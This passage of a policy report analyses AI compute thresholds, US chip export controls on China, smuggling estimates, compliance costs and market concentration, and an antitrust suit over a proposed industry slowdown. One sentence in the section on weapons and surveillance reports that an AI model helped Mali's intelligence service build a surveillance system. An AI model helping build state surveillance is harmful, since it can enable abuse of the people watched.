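Four invented models illustrate the differences. A large company has a flagship trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and a small reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^24. A start-up has an ordinary chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25, and a university has a biology model trained with 6 × 10^23. All but the chatbot are dangerous, so an ideal rule would cover the other three.

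| Rule | Flagship | Small reasoning model | Chatbot | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous result in a capability test | If tested | If tested | No | If tested |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Designation by officials | If they know | If they know | No | If they know and the law allows it |

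Only the lowest threshold is sure to catch all three dangerous models, but it would also catch many harmless ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 operations, about ten times as many as it lists above 10^25. Many developers of such models are small, and few regulators could read that many risk assessments properly.

Heim and Koessler propose higher thresholds for stricter duties. A short notification could be required at a low level of compute, and expensive tests at a higher one. Officials would then at least know about the models below the higher threshold and could decide which to examine. California's duties begin only at 10^26 operations, so a company whose largest model took 10^24 to train has no duties under that law, whatever the model can do.

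## Do chip export controls restrain hostile states?

A compute threshold works only on developers that officials can inspect and punish. American officials can't inspect or punish a laboratory in Beijing, so they try to limit how many advanced chips it can use. The strictest controls apply to 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the evidence concerns China, the only one of the 22 whose models come close to American ones.

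### How the controls changed from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them on 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened and extended the rules.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would also have controlled exports of some AI models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it has never been enforced.

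Policy on individual chips changed even more often. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. It lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on such sales from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

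In November 2026 the administration changed direction again and restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. With so many reversals, researchers can't treat these four years as a single experiment and simply compare China before and after.

### The limit on rented chips

From 2023, Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to end these rentals.

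Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in one of the restricted countries, or owned by one, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). It doesn't matter where the data centre is. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit in H100s is:

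990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750. At 30% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and 14 years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. Chips within the limit are therefore enough to run experiments and serve some customers, but not to train a competitive flagship model.

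A company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among several sites, because data centres that share a workload count as one. It might still rent several smaller clusters for unrelated work. Data centres that already supply more than the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule exempts computers that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

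Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company or belongs to one, in which case the supplier only has to file monthly reports (National Law Review, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. The exemption is probably sensible as a defence against smuggling, but it favours some of the companies that already own the most compute.

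The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill that would let it regulate this, apparently assuming it couldn't already. BIS now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre that loses a large customer because of the rule has good reason to challenge it in court.

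Much will also depend on how many licences BIS grants. It will decide each application individually, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't list the factors the agency will consider.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly what xAI owned at the time. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI compute was smuggled in.

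Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates of the same quantity. One starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of these, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court. Epoch AI lowered the number to account for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which brought it to about 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, and comes to about 700,000.

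The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud has found similar rates. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a discovery rate of 80%, but 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year, 169,000, is close but only partly independent, because Epoch AI took much of its grey-market calculation from CNAS. Customs records are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion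 of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

Smuggling also seems to have grown quickly, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. The American restriction on the H20 may have contributed, since Chinese companies had been buying that chip legally. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls make compute more expensive even for buyers who evade them.

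### Licensed chips and Chinese chips

Chinese companies may be able to buy advanced chips legally as well as from smugglers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The public learned of this on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

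The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Together they could buy about 31% of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

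Few of the chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that sellers had delivered none by May, and that another official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

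If sellers had delivered every chip, China would have gained more compute than smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025. It would also have gained about as much as Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce in 2026:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports of the H20, from 2024 until the restriction of April 2025 | about 220,000 |
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
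| American licences of December 2025 to May 2026, if all the chips had arrived | 880,000 or more |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

Licensing decisions can therefore matter as much as catching smugglers. Officials attached conditions to the H200 licences. For example, a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and buyers must check who uses the chips remotely.

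The White House reportedly approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip partly because officials thought Huawei was catching up. They had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to reporting quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). But Huawei's system needs 384 chips to do this, while Nvidia's has 72.

Huawei can't make enough chips to replace those blocked by export controls. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's newer chips are faster still. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The gap is probably wider in use, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's capacity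 unused.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so its factories can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

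### Whether fewer chips have meant weaker models

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Chinese models lag less than that difference would suggest. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap was always between four and 14 months.

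The American lead seems smaller by other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to MeriTalk. This figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. The 2.7% figure means little by itself, since adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink it without changing either model. On the scale commonly used for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. However, people judging ordinary conversations may miss differences in hacking or scientific ability.

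The gap may have grown in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It suggests that a lag of three to six months could become nine. However, the firm had recently changed its method. The rule on rented chips was also only eight days old, so it can't have affected models that were already finished.

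Chinese developers keep up partly by distillation, or training on the answers of American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose analysis Heffernan summarises, estimates that the American advantage in training compute is about 16-fold. By itself this would imply a lead of 13 months, but distillation recovers about half of it. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

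13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.25 months per doubling

If smuggled chips still make up a third of China's compute, removing them all would raise the American advantage from 16-fold to 24-fold. That is a little more than half a doubling, which would extend the American lead by about two months before accounting for distillation, or one month after. Stopping distillation would add more than six months. This is rough arithmetic from a single estimate, but it suggests that chip controls extend the lead by less than one might expect from the large number of chips involved.

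Even without export controls, American companies would have more compute than Chinese companies because they spend much more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, blamed both export controls and limited capital for Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute. Some of the spending gap may result from the controls, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that the controls keep them from buying.

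The clearest signs that the controls limit Chinese developers come from the developers themselves. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. If it loses access to overseas chips entirely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person familiar with its work said that chips in China couldn't make up the difference. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027.

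These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of American companies' defences against distillation. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and one source blamed this partly on those defences. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the rule to hurt some companies more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot's and Alibaba's 2027 releases fall behind those of Zhipu and DeepSeek, the rule is probably the reason, because all four companies face similar defences against distillation.

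### Weapons, surveillance and hacking

BIS wants to stop hostile governments from using AI to develop weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Slowing a country's commercial AI industry doesn't necessarily prevent this, because its government can give the army and security services first claim on scarce chips.

A Chinese military laboratory could reach the American states' compute threshold with a small share of the country's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that, or 20,000, would be enough to reach the threshold in about 195 days. The government would also have to find the engineers and data, but export controls wouldn't prevent it from getting the chips.

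Expert witnesses told a House committee that China's one-party system made it nearly impossible to keep privately bought chips from helping the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. If the witnesses are right, the customer checks attached to the H200 licences offer little protection.

A chip shortage should matter more for uses that constantly need a lot of compute. Thousands of AI agents searching foreign networks for weaknesses would compete for chips with China's chatbots. Analysing video from a city's cameras also takes many chips, but they needn't be the newest, and Huawei's are probably good enough. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting large-scale hacking than to limiting police surveillance in China.

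Outside testers in Britain and the United States found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. Iran or North Korea could download Kimi K3, so slower progress by Chinese developers also delays what those governments can do without training a large model of their own.

But a state doesn't always need its own model. Mali's intelligence service got its surveillance system with the help of Claude, an American model, and chip controls don't restrict such customers.

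None of this evidence shows that a hostile government abandoned or delayed a particular weapon or surveillance system because it lacked chips. Researchers could look for such cases in the procurement notices that Chinese military and police agencies publish. If agencies cancelled orders or began to ask for smaller systems after the controls tightened, while their other technology purchases continued, that would be better evidence than the performance of commercial chatbots.

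### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters argue that export controls keep China behind in AI during the years that matter most. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in the controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from both measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion from production figures. Even on generous assumptions, it projects that Huawei's output will fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If that is right, selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would relieve a shortage that China can't end by itself.

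Opponents think the controls lead China to learn to manage without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that stronger American controls have coincided with faster chip production in China, and that scarcity probably pushed Chinese developers to use each chip more efficiently. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). These orders give Huawei money for research and Chinese engineers a reason to write software for its chips.

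Both accounts can be true because the controls cover different goods. A ban on finished chips helps Huawei by sending it customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, while the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment keep it from making enough chips for all of them. The worst combination for the United States would be to keep the chip ban but weaken the equipment controls, because Huawei would then have both the customers and the means to supply them.

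Dropping the ban might not end China's drive for self-sufficiency either. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed them again, so it seems willing to accept a shortage to build its own industry. When Chinese developers publish more efficient methods, American companies can use them too, on far more chips.

Huawei's prospects after 2030 are less certain. It plans to stack layers of circuits, which could partly make up for its older manufacturing process. The controls may therefore have their greatest effect this decade. Supporters who expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years consider that worthwhile, but it looks worse to someone who expects the competition to last several decades.

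It is also unclear how much time would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down to make its own models safer. Nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, the controls will lengthen the race without giving American developers a chance to be more careful, and those developers will have the most dangerous models first.

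### Checking where a chip is

Licences are hard to enforce if officials can't tell where a chip has gone. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

Satellite navigation is a poor choice because its signals don't penetrate data centres well and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip replies to a message, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

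greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the reply ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has left Malaysia, because the network may be congested. No reply would justify an inspection.

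This appears to be cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. The system would need 100 to 500 servers around the world, each costing about $25,000 a year, or at most $12.5 million a year in total. That is little compared with the billions of dollars' worth of chips that smugglers may have moved. The bill would allow 180 days to introduce the system. Critics say major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but this objection is weaker if Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary encryption key, as one security specialist argues.

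Customers have reason to worry about privacy, because the company that writes the software update could later write another that collects more data. The method itself reveals a chip's rough distance from a server, not the data the chip is processing, and it doesn't require a switch that could turn the chip off. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has denied that they contain hidden access or "kill switches". Independent experts could address part of the privacy concern by inspecting each update before customers install it.

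The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that owns a chip would have to keep proving where the chip is to satisfy an American law. Foreign governments might decide that such equipment is unsafe for hospitals or ministries and look for another supplier. For now Huawei can't supply many of them, so the risk is probably greater in the long term. Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, have called the bill's requirements burdensome and asked for a technical study before any legislation.

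Location checks would also miss the practice that the November 2026 rule targets, because a chip in Malaysia passes whether its user is a local hospital or a developer in Beijing. Officials would still have to rely on data centres to identify their customers. Host governments could do some of the checking themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Investigators could compare those disclosures with suppliers' records and leave the inspection to Malaysian officials.

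## Do compliance costs entrench the largest firms?

The export rule of November 2026 openly favours American cloud companies over foreign ones. Most safety rules don't explicitly favour any company, but they could still give the largest ones an advantage if no others can afford to comply. Howard and other critics expect this.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small company

A company has to write a safety framework and test its models whether it has 100 employees or 100,000. Suppose this work costs $5 million a year. A company with a research budget of $1 billion would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with a budget of $50 million would spend 10%.

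A size threshold reverses this. If the law exempts the smaller company, its cost falls to zero and only its larger rival pays. But the exemption may also discourage the company from growing. Suppose the $5 million falls due once revenue passes $500 million, and the company keeps 10% of any extra revenue as profit. It then needs this much more revenue just to recover the cost:

$5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million

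A company that expects to level off at $520 million would earn more by staying below the threshold, but one that expects to reach $2 billion would have little reason to. Companies that train frontier models usually aim to grow that much.

### What the EU's model duties might cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) seems to be the only published estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, two rounds of outside evaluation (because it would fail the first), technical documentation and a quality management system. It based its estimate on San Francisco salaries, expert interviews and the cost of similar checks on products such as cars and medical devices.

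| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs are a small share of investment in every row. The share falls steeply because investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold. The critics are therefore right that the burden is heavier for developers that invest less, but on these figures it is too light to keep many developers out.

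The figures may be too low. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, and called the result an upper bound because that draft was the strictest under discussion. But the final Code of Practice requires work that the estimate leaves out, such as reporting incidents and protecting a model's weights against theft. If the true cost were ten times higher, compliance would cost about 4% of the investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations, and 0.7% at 10^26. An added cost of 4% would be noticeable, but a developer would probably still build the model.

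The estimate also assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A start-up that spent €5 million on staff would pay about 3.4% at 10^24 operations instead of 1.34%. But the final Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25, so this start-up would normally be exempt from the expensive safety duties. It would still need documentation and a copyright policy. The European think tank interface notes that the Code includes a standard form for the documentation.

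### The high-risk rules reach many more firms

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will apply to companies that sell AI for purposes such as hiring or credit assessment. Many of these companies are small and have never trained a large model. According to The Future Society, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that technical documentation for one high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000.

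According to Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), the Commission estimated the total compliance cost for the whole economy by treating costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market, without distinguishing companies that make AI from companies that use it. This method can't show whether small firms pay proportionately more, because it assumes that costs rise in line with sales.

Intellera instead modelled a typical smaller provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million to spend on AI research and development. If such a company had no quality system and sold one high-risk product, the Commission's figures would imply:

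€330,000 + €30,000 = €360,000

That is 1.6% of its revenue, but more than a tenth of its AI research budget. A company that already has a quality system, as makers of medical devices usually do, would pay much less. Compliance costs are therefore a more serious worry for this part of the Act than for the model duties. Nobody has measured the actual costs, since the rules for stand-alone systems don't apply until December 2027.

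### California's law

There appears to be no published estimate of what it costs to comply with SB 53. The law requires less than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $520 million, that fine could have reached $52 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be subject to all of the law's requirements.

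Most leading developers had also written safety frameworks before the law required them, so the extra work is probably modest. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may well cost more than anything in SB 53.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

No one has yet measured how AI safety rules affect competition. The best precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law on the use of personal data that took effect on 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, and it changed how websites choose suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and other technology.

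Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded which suppliers each site used and calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly has an index of 10,000 and five firms with 20% each have an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one of the five grows to 40% and the other four shrink to 15%, the index rises to 40² + 4 × 15² = 2,500.

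| | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Index, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Index, advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, websites had cut about 15% of their technology suppliers, mostly small ones, and an index of concentration among those suppliers had risen by 17%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6.2%.

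By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared, although advertising remained about 6% more concentrated than before. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group of unaffected sites. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to small suppliers because the law wasn't being enforced, rather than because those suppliers had learned to comply. If so, a well-enforced law would have had a more lasting effect on competition.

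Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after it. Google lost proportionally fewer customers than its competitors did, so its share across all its services rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points in visitor statistics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 in video and audio players.

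These changes are small, but their explanation matters for AI. A website can share the blame when a supplier mishandles its visitors' data, so it has reason to choose a supplier with good lawyers. A large company also takes less legal risk when it moves data between its own services than two small companies do when they exchange it. Peukert and colleagues avoid firm claims about cause, since other events could have coincided with the law. But they found no significant change among piracy websites, which tend to ignore regulation, so a purely technical explanation is less likely.

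### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million smartphone apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had few users. But the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the apps that were never released probably included some that would have succeeded.

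Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated, the first such purge in its store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

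This is a strong objection to the figure for exits, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business. Still, the GDPR applies to almost any app with European users, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison.

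*Innovation and the GDPR*, a review by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, shares the doubts about the app study but concludes that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. It cites research on German firms up to 2020 in which sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9%, while sales of products that were new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger companies accounted for most of this shift. The research ended too early to show whether the small loss happened only once, in which case it matters little, or recurs every year and adds up.

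### How far the comparison holds

The GDPR applies to small shops as well as to Google, whereas the costly AI duties on model developers apply to a few companies, most of them very large. The AI duties therefore don't put small developers at the same disadvantage. The GDPR also makes it harder to obtain personal data from other companies, which newcomers need more than established firms do. The safety duties on AI models don't restrict any comparable input.

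The comparison works better for the companies that buy AI. Once the high-risk rules apply, a start-up that sells hiring software will need documents and test results from its model's supplier. The start-up may choose Google or OpenAI over a small supplier for the same reason that websites kept Google's advertising platform, even if the small supplier's model is just as good. A standard documentation form that every supplier can complete would reduce the large suppliers' advantage.

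Enforcement may also work differently. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and Johnson and colleagues mention a 2020 survey in which 21 of 30 said they lacked the staff, money or technical means to do so properly. The European Commission supervises model developers itself and has far fewer companies to watch, so the effect of its rules may be less likely to fade.

### Chips, clouds and partnerships

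AI was a concentrated industry before these rules existed. In December 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, The Future Society counted only six private companies worldwide that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. The cost of hardware may explain why there were so few. The Future Society estimated that the chips and other hardware for a model at 10^26 operations cost about €1.94 billion, nearly 1,400 times its estimate for compliance. A developer that rents its chips needs less money at the start, but still far more than it would spend on compliance.

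The spending gap has since grown, as the largest American technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some of them also rent computing power to developers they compete with, and nearly all developers depend on Nvidia's chips.

Competition authorities have paid most attention to these relationships. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the partners had gained some control rights and access to confidential information. The staff warned that such deals could make it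 harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other start-ups to obtain computing power, but did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Regulation can also strengthen the advantage that established companies get from their data. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of firms that sell voice assistants and similar AI products. The study found that after California passed a privacy law restricting the trade in data, firms with large stores of their own data improved their finances and customer satisfaction more than the others did.

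A company can also use one product to promote another, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above its rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A company that owns a search engine, a phone operating system or an office suite can promote its own AI assistant in the same way, and could still do so if every safety law were repealed.

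### Who lobbies for the rules

Companies' positions on safety rules don't fit well with the idea that the rules protect the leading companies. If they did, we would expect those companies to support the rules and smaller ones to object. But Meta, one of the largest, refused to sign the EU's Code, while the much smaller Mistral AI signed it. In California, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later.

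Some small companies have asked for regulation of large ones. According to The Future Society, start-ups and other small firms were among those that objected to exempting general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act while it was being negotiated in 2023. They had a commercial reason to object, since an exemption would have left more of the testing to them.

Governments also lobby for their own companies. France and Germany wanted a higher EU compute threshold, which could have helped Mistral AI compete with American companies, although Mistral's models might be no safer.

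Companies' public positions are weak evidence of what they want. A company can endorse a bill because it expects a harsher one otherwise, or praise the bill's principle while quietly lobbying for a weaker text. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about this quiet lobbying.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).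 They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that subscribers will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the agreement to a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July 2026. The signers mentioned strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

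The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their case therefore depends on whether the leaders made an agreement or merely said similar things. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. The plaintiffs could cite this as evidence that he knew such cooperation was legally risky, while the companies could cite it as evidence that they had not yet made a deal. The two sides could also dispute Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, since it could refer to joint action or to OpenAI's own safety work.

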